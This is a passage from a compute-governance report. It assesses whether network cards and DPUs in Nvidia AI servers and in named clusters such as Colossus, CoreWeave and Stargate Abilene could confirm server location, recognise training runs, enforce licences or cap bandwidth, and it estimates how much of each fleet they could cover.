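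|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | None listed | Not applicable | Small programs at most; to check | Secure boot; attestation to check | Already one | Plain NIC |
| ConnectX-8 SuperNIC | None listed | Not applicable | Small programs, managed by the host | Yes, SPDM 1.1 | Already one | Plain NIC |
| ConnectX-9 SuperNIC | None listed | Not applicable | Some programmable functions; access to check | Yes, SPDM 1.1 and 1.2 | Already one | Plain NIC |
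| BlueField-3 DPU | 16 Arm cores, 32 GB | Yes | Yes, Linux applications | Secure boot; attestation to check | Yes, unless locked | DPU |
| BlueField-3 SuperNIC | 8 Arm cores, 16 GB | No | Yes, once in DPU mode | Secure boot; attestation to check | Ships as one; can switch either way | DPU hardware, inactive as shipped |
| AMD Pollara and Vulcano | Probably none for customers' use | Not applicable | Pipeline rules; to check | To check | Already one | Probably a plain NIC |
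| AMD Pensando DPUs | Yes, by product category | To check | To check | To check | To check | Probably a DPU |
| Broadcom Thor 2 and Thor Ultra | Probably none for customers' use | Not applicable | To check | To check | Already one | Probably a plain NIC |
| Intel E2100 and E2200 | Yes, by product category | To check | To check | To check | To check | DPU |

"Plain NIC" covers a wide range of cards here. A ConnectX-9 is far more capable than a basic network card, but it has no operating system on which an operator or regulator could install an independent monitor.

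### What the cards without an operating system could still do

Some of the five governance functions need much less than a DPU. A plain NIC with attestation, such as ConnectX-8 or ConnectX-9, can help confirm that a server exists. ConnectX-8 stores the key for its root of trust, the hardware its security checks rely on, in fuses on the chip.

Evidence of location would be weaker, because a verifier's challenge would probably have to reach the card through the host or the server's BMC, which would delay the reply. If the delay were ten milliseconds, the verifier couldn't rule out that the card was another 1,000 km away.

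ConnectX-8's datasheet lists two features that could help recognise training. Per-flow statistics could supply the volume and timing of back-end traffic, and flow mirroring could copy selected packets to a separate machine for analysis. The card also supports quality-of-service controls, which can divide bandwidth between types of traffic and might help cap the links between pods. On a standalone card, though, the host configures all of these features, so they would be of little use against a bare-metal tenant or a developer that owns the cluster, unless something outside the host managed the card.

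Refusing to start an unlicensed server is harder still. ConnectX-8 accepts only officially approved firmware, so a regulator could not add a licence check, but Nvidia perhaps could. A back-end card that stopped carrying traffic when its licence expired would prevent training across several servers, though the GPUs inside each server could keep working together over NVLink. The datasheet lists no such feature. Hashing all incoming and outgoing data is the least plausible function for these cards, because it would be a heavy load even for a DPU.

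### The cost of counting every SuperNIC as a DPU

A 2023 entry in *SuperNICs*, Nvidia's list of its articles, defines a SuperNIC only by its purpose, which is to connect GPU servers. ConnectX-8 can therefore be called a SuperNIC even though it has no general-purpose processor.

Suppose a fleet has 100 units of compute, and an analyst wants to know how much of it DPUs could monitor for signs of training. On the back end, the servers holding 50 units have ConnectX-8 SuperNICs, those holding 30 have BlueField-3 SuperNICs, and those holding 20 have ConnectX-7 cards. None of the servers has a DPU anywhere else. Only the BlueField-3 cards are DPU-class hardware, so *a* is 30%. Counting every SuperNIC as a DPU would wrongly give 80%. All the BlueField-3 cards are on the right network, so *b* is 100%. If they are still in the mode they shipped in, *c* is zero, and so is coverage.

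The opposite mistake is to exclude every SuperNIC. The *Survey on Heterogeneous Computing* does so because SuperNICs focus on traffic between GPUs and do not specialise in computation on the card. That description fits ConnectX-8 well, but each BlueField-3 SuperNIC has eight Arm cores. In the invented fleet, excluding every SuperNIC would leave out 30 units that the operators could bring within the regime's reach by changing a setting and resetting the cards.

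An estimate should therefore give two figures for BlueField-3 SuperNICs. The first is coverage in the current mode, which should be counted as zero unless there is evidence that the operator changed the mode. The second is the maximum coverage if operators switched modes, here 30%, before accounting for whether the smaller processor can do the work and whether the operators would agree to switch.

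### Why market figures cannot stand in for coverage

Without an inventory, the analyst may turn to market research. The *Survey on Heterogeneous Computing* cites a projection by the research firm Dell'Oro Group that SmartNICs will overtake traditional NICs in market share by 2027. This projection does not establish that more than half of servers will soon have a DPU.

The projection does not support this, partly because "SmartNIC" is a broader category than "DPU". The survey uses ServeTheHome's classification, in which a SmartNIC has a programmable pipeline and a DPU also has its own processor, memory and storage. It treats DPUs as an advanced class of SmartNIC and also counts Nvidia's SuperNICs as SmartNICs. By those definitions, if SmartNICs have a 60% share, the DPU share could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The survey also cautions that not everyone in the industry accepts these classes.

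A figure for "DPUs" alone would remove only some of the confusion. It might or might not include BlueField-3 SuperNICs and the cards that cloud companies build for themselves, depending on who compiled it. The abbreviation is also used for products that aren't network cards, including deep-learning processing units and chips that compute inside memory.

Market share may also refer to revenue rather than cards sold, and DPUs cost more than plain NICs. If DPUs make up 20% of the cards sold and cost four times as much as the rest, they bring in half of the revenue. A reader who mistook that half for the DPUs' share of cards would overstate their share by a factor of two and a half.

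Counting cards instead can make coverage look too low. In a GPU server with eight plain back-end cards and one front-end DPU, one card in nine is a DPU, or 11%. If every server in the fleet has that layout, all of the fleet's compute is in servers with a DPU, so *a* is 100%. Coverage could be close to 100% for confirming that the servers exist but would be zero for monitoring traffic between the GPUs, so 11% is not a useful estimate of either.

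Sales figures also describe a single year, whereas coverage depends on everything now installed. Figures for the whole data-centre market include web servers and storage machines without accelerators. At most, market figures can help check an inventory. For example, an estimate that implied more installed BlueField-3 DPUs than Nvidia had ever shipped would be wrong.

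## Where the card sits in Nvidia's servers, from Hopper to Vera Rubin

Server specifications show where a card sits, which sales figures do not. For each generation of AI server, Nvidia publishes a reference design that gives the number and type of network cards and the network each card serves. An analyst who knows which design a cluster follows can use it to make a first estimate of *a*, the share of compute in servers with a DPU, and of *b*, the share for which the DPU is on the path that a function needs.

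Nvidia sells complete systems under the name DGX. It also supplies GPU boards (HGX) and rack designs to manufacturers such as Supermicro and Lenovo, whose customers can choose other network cards. The default card counts are therefore only a starting point, and a purchase record should override them.

| Design | GPUs | Back-end cards | Front-end cards | Back-end cards per GPU | Front-end cards per GPU |
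|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, per server | 8 | 8 ConnectX-7 | 2 ConnectX-7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| DGX B200, per server | 8 | 8 ConnectX-7 | 2 BlueField-3 DPUs | 1 | 0.25 |
| GB200 NVL72, per tray | 4 | 4 ConnectX-7 | 2 BlueField-3 DPUs | 1 | 0.5 |
| GB300 NVL72, per tray | 4 | 4 ConnectX-8 | 1 BlueField-3 DPU | 1 | 0.25 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, per tray | 4 | 8 ConnectX-9 | 1 BlueField-4 DPU | 2 | 0.25 |

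An NVL72 rack holds 18 trays. Each tray is a separate server with four GPUs and its own operating system, but NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in the rack.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia shipped the DGX H100, from the Hopper generation, with two ConnectX-7 cards for the front end, according to its user guide. Nvidia's *Core Components* also lists only ConnectX-7 for the DGX H100 and H200. But an early datasheet (Nvidia, 2022) listed two BlueField-3 DPUs for the front end, and an analyst who relied on it would set *a* at 100% for a fleet of DGX H100s, when the right figure is zero. Other companies' H100 servers may contain DPUs, but that needs separate evidence.

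The DGX B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has two DPUs, which connect the server to storage and to in-band management (administration over the ordinary network instead of a separate port). Eight ConnectX-7 cards carry the training traffic. Nvidia's guide to the system also refers readers to instructions for putting the DPUs in NIC mode, so an analyst can't assume the DPUs' processors are active.

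The same guide lists an optional card with two 100 Gb/s Ethernet ports and an optional 10 Gb/s port, both for system management. These ports matter for any function that depends on monitoring everything that leaves the server, because a one-terabyte model could leave through a single 100 Gb/s port in 80 seconds without passing through either DPU.

In GB200 racks, the ConnectX-7 cards and the BlueField-3 DPUs are on physically separate networks. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a cluster of these racks in which the ConnectX-7 cards are on an InfiniBand network between racks, and the DPUs are on an Ethernet network for storage, management and internet access. The gradients that travel between racks therefore never reach a DPU. Nvidia also specifies that the customer owns and manages the hardware, so the party that a regulator would want to inspect controls the DPUs.

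Nvidia's *Hardware* confirms that Nvidia's own GB200 tray has two DPUs, but Supermicro lists "up to 2" for its version. A Supermicro GB200 rack could therefore have fewer DPUs, or perhaps none, and only the purchase order would show how many.

With GB300, Nvidia doubled the speed of the back-end cards to 800 Gb/s and halved the number of DPUs per rack. A GB300 rack has 72 ConnectX-8 cards and 18 BlueField-3 DPUs, according to Nvidia's *Appendix B*, and Nvidia gives the same totals for its DGX version. The DGX GB200 rack has 36 DPUs for the same number of GPUs. If an analyst knew only that an operator had bought 1,000 front-end DPUs, the 1,000 DPUs could be for 2,000 GPUs in GB200 racks or 4,000 in GB300 racks.

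Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* states that the BlueField-3 in its GB300 design runs in DPU mode, and that "all network communication to the host flows through" a virtual switch controlled by the DPU's Arm cores. The second statement can only be true of traffic that reaches the DPU, because the four ConnectX-8 cards have their own connections to the network. Those cards can carry 3.2 Tb/s in total and the DPU can carry about 0.4 Tb/s, which is 11% of their combined capacity.

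### The exception: BlueField-3 on the back end

Some Blackwell servers have BlueField-3 cards on both networks. This layout comes from Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet design for AI clusters, which xAI used for its Colossus cluster. For servers with eight B200 GPUs, Supermicro (2025) offers a choice of eight ConnectX-7 cards or eight BlueField-3 SuperNICs on the back end. Either way, the recommended configuration also has two BlueField-3 DPUs. Lenovo Press describes a similar choice for one Lenovo server, with BlueField-3 cards for Ethernet and ConnectX-7 cards for InfiniBand.

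With the BlueField-3 option, Supermicro's server has ten cards with DPU-class hardware for eight GPUs, and the gradients and stored data both pass through these cards. This is the closest any design in the table comes to putting a DPU on every network path. But the SuperNICs ship in NIC mode, and until the operator switches them to DPU mode, *c* is zero for back-end functions.

A Spectrum-X cluster does not necessarily have this layout. Nvidia also offers Spectrum-X Ethernet for Vera Rubin racks, whose back-end cards are ConnectX-9s with no general-purpose cores. Ethernet does not identify the card in a B200 server either, since ConnectX-7 supports both Ethernet and InfiniBand. A B200 server with an InfiniBand back end probably uses ConnectX-7, but an analyst needs a part number to classify one with an Ethernet back end.

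### How BlueField Astra works

Until Vera Rubin, software on the host normally configured the back-end cards, which left a bare-metal tenant in control of them. In January 2026, Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, which moves this configuration to the front-end DPU.

The DPU, BlueField-4, has six times the computing power of BlueField-3, according to Nvidia. Its datasheet lists 64 Arm cores, up to 128 GB of memory, 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth and attestation through SPDM. The card also has its own BMC and a separate management port.

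Astra works roughly as follows:

1. The cloud company runs its management software on the BlueField-4's Arm cores, outside the tenant's operating system.
2. The BlueField-4 has a dedicated link to each of the eight ConnectX-9 cards in the tray. ServeTheHome, which watched Nvidia demonstrate the system, took these to be PCIe links.
3. Over these links, the BlueField-4 installs policies on the cards, such as rules that keep one tenant's traffic away from another's.
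4. The GPUs send and receive data through the ConnectX-9 cards, which enforce the policies in hardware as packets pass.
5. The BlueField-4 reads telemetry from the cards, meaning measurements of their traffic and condition, and the company's software can change the policies in response.

According to Nvidia, a tenant can use the ConnectX-9 cards to move data but cannot see or change the provider's configuration. If that is true, Astra removes the main weakness of a plain NIC as a governance tool, which is that the host controls it. The tray's owner still has full control, as with other DPUs.

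Nvidia (August 2026) says Astra also coordinates encryption keys across the two networks. This could help a verifier with a separate network tap, since the operator could use the DPU to supply the keys for traffic the ConnectX-9 cards had encrypted. It would not help if the training software encrypted the data before handing it to the card. Nvidia describes the feature as protection for tenants, and its use for verification is only an inference.

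A server with a BlueField-4 does not necessarily have Astra. Nvidia's datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms, and the company also sells BlueField-4 as an ordinary plug-in card. On its own, such a card would be a front-end DPU with no control over the back end. Some cloud companies replace Nvidia's DPU with their own offload card, and the specification for Nvidia's tray doesn't show what that card controls.

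Another problem in counting cards is that Nvidia also uses the name BlueField-4 for a storage processor with a different CPU. Nvidia (2026) describes whole racks of these processors for storing data that models reuse during inference. Those racks are not GPU servers, so their BlueField-4 processors should not count towards *a*.

### Control of the traffic without its contents

Nvidia has described Astra in ways that seem to conflict. In January, it said that "the DPU controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia's speakers went further at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, and said that the DPU "owns the data path". Yet in August, Nvidia said that Astra applies consistent policies "without routing all east-west traffic through the 800 Gb/s interface" of the BlueField-4.

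The January and August statements are compatible if "controls" refers to the control path. The BlueField-4 determines what the ConnectX-9 cards may do, but those cards forward packets directly to the back-end network. This makes "owns the data path" harder to defend, at least for the back end.

The eight ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin tray each run at 0.8 Tb/s, for a total of 6.4 Tb/s. The BlueField-4 adds another 0.8 Tb/s, which brings the tray to 7.2 Tb/s. At full speed, only about 11% of the network traffic (0.8/7.2) crosses the DPU, the same share as in a GB300 tray. Astra gives the DPU control over how the other 89% travels.

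Nvidia's Hot Chips slides nevertheless presented the system as a DPU with about 7 Tb/s of bandwidth. The DPU can inspect only about a ninth of that data, and a tray would need eight more BlueField-4s to pass every packet through one. Nvidia says it avoided a similar arrangement, in which each network card has its own processor and memory, because it would use four times as much power.

The August wording does not rule out sending some back-end traffic to the DPU. For instance, a ConnectX-9 card might be able to copy selected packets to it, though Nvidia's descriptions of Astra mention no such feature. Even with no front-end traffic to handle, a BlueField-4 that processes 800 Gb/s could take in only an eighth of what the back-end cards can send, so it would have to rely on samples.

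If Astra works as Nvidia describes, the DPU definitely gains telemetry. Regular bursts of traffic on all eight cards could indicate that a tray was exchanging gradients with other racks. The telemetry would not contain the gradients, so a verifier could not use it to check that the cluster was training the declared model.

No independent test of Astra appears to have been published by early October 2026. At Hot Chips, Nvidia charted its own measurements, which showed bandwidth rising in proportion to the number of network cards. It also ran a live demonstration in which all the ConnectX-9 cards and the traffic across them were visible from the BlueField-4. ServeTheHome judged that the scaling "holds up on paper". Neither tested whether a hostile tenant could get around the policies, the question that matters most for governance. Until someone tests that, an estimate that depends on Astra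 should give coverage both with and without it.

### Traffic that no network card carries

All of these percentages leave out NVLink. In a DGX H100, any traffic to another server has to use a network card. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink also connects GPUs in different servers. The rack's eighteen servers can therefore train a model together without sending any gradients through a network card, and a monitor on the cards would miss that traffic.

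Published speeds for NVLink and the back-end network usually can't be compared directly, because manufacturers give NVLink bandwidth in bytes per second for both directions combined and a network card's speed in bits per second for one direction. Sources also differ on the bandwidth of NVLink 6, the version in Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (March 2026) gives 3.6 TB/s per GPU for both directions combined, while Nvidia's current specification gives 3 TB/s.

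Nvidia made the change in early September without announcing it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* relays a report that the signals were not clean enough at the higher speed. The lower figure is the better one to use because Nvidia now publishes it for the product.

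NVLink's 3 TB/s counts both directions, so it carries 1.5 TB/s each way. The back-end cards provide 1.6 Tb/s per GPU each way, or 0.2 TB/s at eight bits to the byte. NVLink can therefore carry 7.5 times as much as the back-end network, compared with nine times under the old figure. Dividing 3 TB/s by 0.2 TB/s would give 15, but only the NVLink number includes both directions.

| Design | NVLink per GPU, each way | Back end per GPU, each way | NVLink as a multiple of the back end |
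|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 9 |
| DGX B200 and GB200 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 |
| GB300 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 7.5 |

The front end has the least bandwidth. One BlueField-4 shared by four GPUs gives each GPU 25 GB/s in each direction. The three connections together give each GPU 1,725 GB/s, of which NVLink provides 87%, the back end about 12% and the DPU 1.4%. A monitor that could read every packet crossing the DPU would therefore cover 1.4% of the tray's communication capacity.

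Nvidia's specification also lists a "networking bandwidth" of 0.45 TB/s per GPU, which counts both directions. The figure for one direction is 0.225 TB/s, which exceeds the back end's 0.2 TB/s by exactly the DPU's 25 GB/s per GPU. TechRadar noted that Nvidia's listed network bandwidth rose by 12.5% in most configurations while other figures fell. Counting the DPU probably explains that rise too, because adding the BlueField-4's 0.8 Tb/s to the back-end cards' 6.4 Tb/s gives exactly 12.5% more. If so, the back end did not get any faster.

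NVLink's share of the traffic can also differ from its share of the capacity, because it depends on how engineers divide the model, and a job may leave either network idle much of the time. Larger NVLink groups let engineers keep more of the traffic inside the rack. *Mixture-of-experts* models, for example, send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, so their GPUs constantly exchange data. According to Tom's Hardware, the NVLink 6 switches contain computing hardware that speeds up these exchanges.

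The blind spot is still limited for frontier training. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 555 racks, for a 100-megawatt data centre. A job that used only NVLink would be limited to one rack, or less than 0.2% of the site's GPUs. Anything larger has to use the back-end cards, at least for gradients or data passed between stages of the model. A verifier who relied on those cards could miss a small experiment, but would have a chance of noticing a training run that used hundreds of racks.

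To monitor traffic within a rack, the verifier would have to look at the NVLink switches. In GB200 racks, these sit in nine separate trays with their own operating system, telemetry and BMCs, as Nvidia's *Hardware* describes. The switches might be able to report how much data the GPUs exchange, but they are not network cards, so a regime that included them would differ from one based on DPUs.

### Which functions each design could support

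The ratings below of each design on the five governance functions assume that the operator cooperates, the DPU's processor is active, and someone writes the necessary software.

| Function | DGX H100 | DGX B200, GB200 and GB300 | B200 server with BlueField-3 SuperNICs | Vera Rubin with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm existence and location | Not with a DPU | Yes, if attestation checks out | Yes, if attestation checks out | Yes |
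| Refuse to start | No | Only if the owner cannot start the server another way | Only if the owner cannot start the server another way | Plausible, with the same condition |
| Hash everything in and out | No | Right position, probably too little processing power | Right position, probably too little processing power | Right position, but not at full speed |
| Recognise training | No | No | Patterns and perhaps samples, after a change of mode | Patterns, but not contents |
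| Cap bandwidth between pods | No | No | Perhaps, after a change of mode | Plausible, at the edge of each rack |

Confirming that a server exists is the most secure use of the card. BlueField-3 and BlueField-4 each have their own management port, so a verifier could send a challenge to the card without going through the host, which would remove one source of delay from a location check. BlueField-4 is the stronger candidate because its datasheet lists attestation.

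Using the DPU to block startup is harder in the Blackwell systems, because the DGX B200 and the GB200 and GB300 trays all have a local drive for the operating system, and an owner could start the server from it without the DPU. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia claims that the BlueField-4 can start servers and load their operating system over the network. Astra might allow a second lock, in which the DPU would not configure an unlicensed tray's ConnectX-9 cards. The tray could then not join a training job across racks, although its GPUs could still work with others in their rack. This lock would fail if the cards carried traffic without instructions from the DPU, and Nvidia's descriptions of Astra do not cover that case.

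Hashing all the front-end traffic would strain even a BlueField-4's memory bandwidth. At full speed the card handles 100 GB per second in each direction, or 200 GB per second in total. Nvidia's datasheet lists dedicated hardware for encryption but not for hashing. To hash the data in software, the card would normally write each byte to memory and read it back, which would take about 400 GB per second of memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports that it has 275 GB per second. According to Nvidia, BlueField-3 has a quarter of that, or about 69 GB per second, which would not be enough for even one direction at 400 Gb/s. Real front-end traffic may stay well below these speeds, and some data might never leave the processor's cache.

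Vera Rubin makes the biggest difference to capping bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's limit on traffic leaving a pod was awkward for H100 servers because the same back-end cards also carried traffic within the pod. An NVL72 rack is a ready-made pod whose 72 GPUs can communicate with each other over NVLink, so the network cards could apply one strict limit to all the traffic they send out of the rack. The rack's 18 BlueField-4 DPUs would manage the limit on its 144 ConnectX-9 cards and on their own ports.

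Nobody has shown that Astra can do this. Nvidia describes policies for isolating tenants but none for limiting a rack to a tiny fraction of its normal bandwidth, so an analyst would need to check whether the software allows it. A Vera Rubin rack has more than twice the computing power of the 128-GPU pod in Scher and Thiergart's example, so their limit of 1 Mb/s would need to be recalculated.

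## Clusters whose operators buy their network cards

Coverage depends on which network cards operators installed, and these may differ from the ones Nvidia recommends in its reference designs. Few companies publish a parts list for a training cluster, so an inventory has to combine operators' statements, suppliers' announcements and accounts from the occasional outside visitor, which are not equally reliable.

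### Grading the evidence

Four grades are enough for the clusters below.

- Operator evidence comes from the company that runs the cluster. The company knows what it installed, though its marketing pages may exaggerate.
- Vendor evidence comes from the manufacturer, which knows what it sold. Its announcements often mix deliveries with orders and seldom mention how the customer configured the cards.
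- Outside evidence comes from a visitor who saw the hardware, or from a journalist or analyst who studied a company's filings.
- Inference fills the gap when nobody names the card. The analyst works it out from a reference design or from other equipment in the cluster.

Each card needs its own grade, because a cluster can have a confirmed card on one network and a guess on the other.

Inferring a cluster's network cards from Nvidia's reference design can give the wrong answer, as OpenAI's clusters show. The reference design for GB200 racks has ConnectX-7 cards on the back end, at 400 Gb/s. But *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describes GB200 clusters with ConnectX-8 cards at 800 Gb/s. Both cards are plain NICs, so this error would not affect a count of DPUs. With a different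 pair of cards, the same method could count a DPU that isn't there or miss one.

### Colossus, the most favourable case

Nvidia (2024) announced in October that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which xAI was using to train its Grok models, had 100,000 Hopper GPUs connected by Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField-3 SuperNICs. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, based on a site visit, reports that each GPU has its own BlueField-3 SuperNIC and that a ninth 400 Gb/s link connects each server's main processors to a separate network. Its author, Kennedy, discloses that Supermicro sponsored the account, so it is not fully independent, but it agrees with Nvidia about which back-end card the cluster uses.

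Colossus had 100,000 SuperNICs in 12,500 servers, with eight GPUs per server. If each card had 8 Arm cores and 16 GB of memory, the cards would have 800,000 cores and 1.6 petabytes of memory in total. One likely model from Nvidia's list is the B3140H, which ships in Ethernet mode.

Neither account names the ninth card. Nvidia's H100 design has ConnectX-7 cards on the front end, which makes a plain NIC the best guess.

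Among the clusters in this inventory whose network cards are known, only Colossus has a general-purpose processor on the path gradients take between servers. Every Colossus server contains DPU-class cards, so *a* is 100%. The other fractions depend on what a regime would require the cards to do.

The layout helps most with recognising training. In DPU mode, the Arm cores could log new connections, and the logs from all 100,000 cards would show which GPUs had worked together. An auditor needs this information to check the reported size of a training run. The card's traffic counters could also record how much data moved and when.

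Inspecting the data itself would be much harder. At 400 Gb/s, a card can receive about 12 million 4 KB packets every second. If eight cores shared the work, each would have about 0.66 microseconds per packet. If the card sampled one packet in a thousand, each core would have about 0.66 milliseconds per sampled packet, enough to hash it or copy it elsewhere.

The SuperNICs could also enforce licensing. In DPU mode, the software that loads a card's forwarding rules could require a valid licence first, and a server without one could not join a larger job over the back-end network. xAI could bypass this licence check by switching the card back to NIC mode or replacing it with a ConnectX-7, so the check would have to be combined with inspections or regular attestation.

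A bandwidth cap on the back-end network cards would miss each server's ninth card, which connects it to the front-end network. In Colossus, a pod of 128 GPUs has 16 servers, whose front-end cards can together carry 6.4 Tb/s, or 6.4 million times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s. xAI could move gradients over that network at up to an eighth of the back end's speed. To prevent this, the regime would also have to restrict the front-end cards or switches.

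| Function | GPUs in reach in NIC mode | GPUs in reach in DPU mode | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm existence and location | None through the card's processor | 100,000, if attestation checks out | Move the GPUs and leave the cards |
| Refuse to start | None | 100,000, for jobs larger than one server | Change the mode or replace the cards |
| Hash everything in and out | None | None, if the front-end card is a plain NIC | Not applicable |
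| Recognise training | None through the card's processor | 100,000, from patterns and samples | Send gradients over the front end |
| Cap bandwidth between pods | None | None, unless something else limits the front end | Send gradients over the front end |

The difference between the two middle columns depends on a setting that neither Nvidia's announcement nor ServeTheHome's account mentions. NIC mode seems more likely, because SuperNICs ship in that mode and a company that trains its own models has little reason to isolate tenants. xAI also had little time to set up 100,000 additional Linux computers, since training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. This evidence is circumstantial, but an inspector could settle the matter by reading the setting on the installed cards.

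The two accounts also do not identify who manages the cards. Presumably xAI does, since it operates the cluster and develops the models. If so, *d* is zero unless a law or agreement requires xAI to cooperate.

On present evidence, the estimate for recognising training on Colossus is therefore zero, with a maximum of 100%. To reach the maximum, xAI would have to switch the cards in all 12,500 servers to DPU mode, and it would first want to know how this would affect speed. Nvidia claims 95% data throughput for Colossus, against 60% for standard Ethernet, but does not say whether DPU mode would preserve that advantage.

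### What xAI built next

In October 2024, xAI was already expanding Colossus to 200,000 Hopper GPUs. Nvidia did not specify the network cards for the second 100,000. xAI may well have bought the same cards as for the first 100,000, since a uniform network is easier to run, but the added GPUs should stay in a separate segment until someone confirms this.

Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, is also unclassified. If it uses GB200 or GB300 racks built to Nvidia's design, it has plain ConnectX cards on the back end and DPUs on the front end, the reverse of the original Colossus. In that case, its DPUs could not observe gradients, and the Colossus result would not apply to it.

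xAI's next purchases probably won't put DPUs back on the gradient path. Nvidia names SpaceXAI, as it now calls xAI, among the first companies to adopt its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch. The matching back-end card is the ConnectX-9. A DPU could still control those cards through BlueField Astra, but it would not carry their traffic.

### CoreWeave, where the DPUs are running

CoreWeave rents GPUs to AI developers. It had 250,000 of them, all made by Nvidia, in 32 data centres, according to Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025).

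CoreWeave says in *Powering the Future of Innovation* that it has put BlueField DPUs into "every CoreWeave server for years", the broadest claim by any operator in this inventory. Taken literally, this makes *a* 100% for its whole fleet. But the claim comes from a promotional article that gives no models or dates. Some older servers may have BlueField-2 cards, whose security features vary by part number.

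For CoreWeave, unlike Colossus, there is evidence that the cards' processors are active. Nvidia reports that CoreWeave runs a routing service in a container on BlueField-3 cards, which gives each tenant a separate virtual network. The cards also run CoreWeave's internet gateway, which translates between private addresses inside the data centre and public addresses outside. A card in NIC mode could do neither job, so an analyst can rule out an inactive processor in servers with this setup. However, *c* also depends on whether the card has enough capacity left for a governance program.

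Such a program could record which outside addresses a tenant's servers contacted and how much data they sent. It could not observe gradients, because CoreWeave connects its GPUs through a separate InfiniBand network.

Nvidia's account names the InfiniBand switches but not the back-end cards, which are probably ConnectX-7s. Futuriom gives the capacity of the GPU network as 3,200 Gb/s, which matches eight 400 Gb/s cards per server, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 designs both use eight ConnectX-7s. The cards could instead be BlueField-3 SuperNICs, since Nvidia sells one, the B3140L, that comes set to InfiniBand at 400 Gb/s.

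A domestic regime may find CoreWeave easier to reach than xAI, even though CoreWeave's cards are in a less useful position. CoreWeave already manages the DPUs, and its tenants can't control them. With the company's help, a regulator could confirm that the servers exist without any card having to be replaced or switched to another mode.

Some of CoreWeave's DPUs add nothing to *a* because they are in its storage service, whose units contain no GPUs. CoreWeave built the service with the storage company VAST Data, using BlueField cards in place of ordinary server processors. Nvidia reports that this raised a storage unit's throughput from 40 to 64 GB per second and cut its power use from 1,200 to 500 watts, although some of the power saving came from better drives. The units could still matter to a regulator who wants to record checkpoints, because any checkpoint a customer saves to the service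 has to pass through them.

CoreWeave says it plans to use Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture) on its newest systems to isolate its tenants more finely. This would give its DPUs control over the back-end cards in a data centre with outside customers. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave and Oracle, among others, but a running rack does not prove that Astra is active.

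### Oracle and the Stargate site at Abilene

Oracle says it uses BlueField-3 DPUs in production in the Nvidia GPU servers it rents out, but it does not say which network they serve. Nvidia's Blackwell designs and Oracle's emphasis on security both suggest the front-end network.

Oracle built its best-known cluster, in Abilene, Texas, with OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Identifying the cluster's back-end network card takes several steps because the main sources describe the network protocol but don't list the parts.

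OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that all of its largest GB200 supercomputers, including Abilene, use the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC on Nvidia's ConnectX-8, AMD's Pollara and Vulcano, and Broadcom's Thor Ultra network cards, and do not list BlueField. Both GB200 clusters in their paper have ConnectX-8 cards. Nvidia says that MRC runs on its ConnectX SuperNICs and that Abilene relies on the protocol. The back end at Abilene therefore almost certainly uses ConnectX-8 and has no DPU.

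The number of GPUs is less certain. Araujo and colleagues report training jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs but do not name the sites. The cluster that ran the 50,000-GPU job splits each 800 Gb/s card into four 200 Gb/s links. Oracle's *Introduction* to its multiplanar network gives the same arrangement as an example, so the cluster may be Abilene, but the network layout alone is not enough to confirm the site. The size of a job also does not establish the size of a cluster, which may contain GPUs that the job did not use.

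### How MRC affects monitoring

MRC makes the network card a better place to monitor training, and some other places worse. Under the older RoCE protocol, a transfer normally follows one path through the network. An MRC card works differently:

1. It chooses a set of paths to the destination, typically 128 to 256.
2. It sends each packet along a different path and writes the full route into the packet's address.
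3. If a packet disappears, the card stops using that path, sends the packet again by another route, and later tests whether the failed path has recovered.

A tap on a single path between switches would therefore capture less than 1% of a transfer. A tap on one of the four links between the card and the first switches would capture about a quarter. The complete transfer is found only in the servers at either end, where the network card handles every packet. At Abilene, that card has no general-purpose processor that could run a monitor.

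Network taps could still work if a verifier installed enough of them. Every MRC data packet includes the memory address where the receiving card should place it, so a verifier who collected packets from all the links could put them back in order.

Even without a DPU, software can already reveal which servers belong to the same cluster. Araujo and colleagues describe Clustermapper, a program that runs an agent on every server. Together the agents test every network link each millisecond to find faults. A regulator could learn a good deal from their records, but would have to trust the company that controls the servers not to alter them.

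The customer may also control the back-end cards. Oracle says it lets key customers design their own software and firmware for the network cards, as well as the system that manages them. OpenAI helped develop MRC, so it is probably one of these customers. If so, OpenAI, the developer under inspection, decides how the back-end cards at Abilene behave. Oracle's cooperation might then give a regulator control of the front-end DPUs but not the back-end ConnectX-8s.

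Astra might not change this, because a cloud company could let a large customer configure the back-end cards. Two Vera Rubin clusters with identical hardware could then have different values of *d*.

### Oracle's newer DPU and its own card

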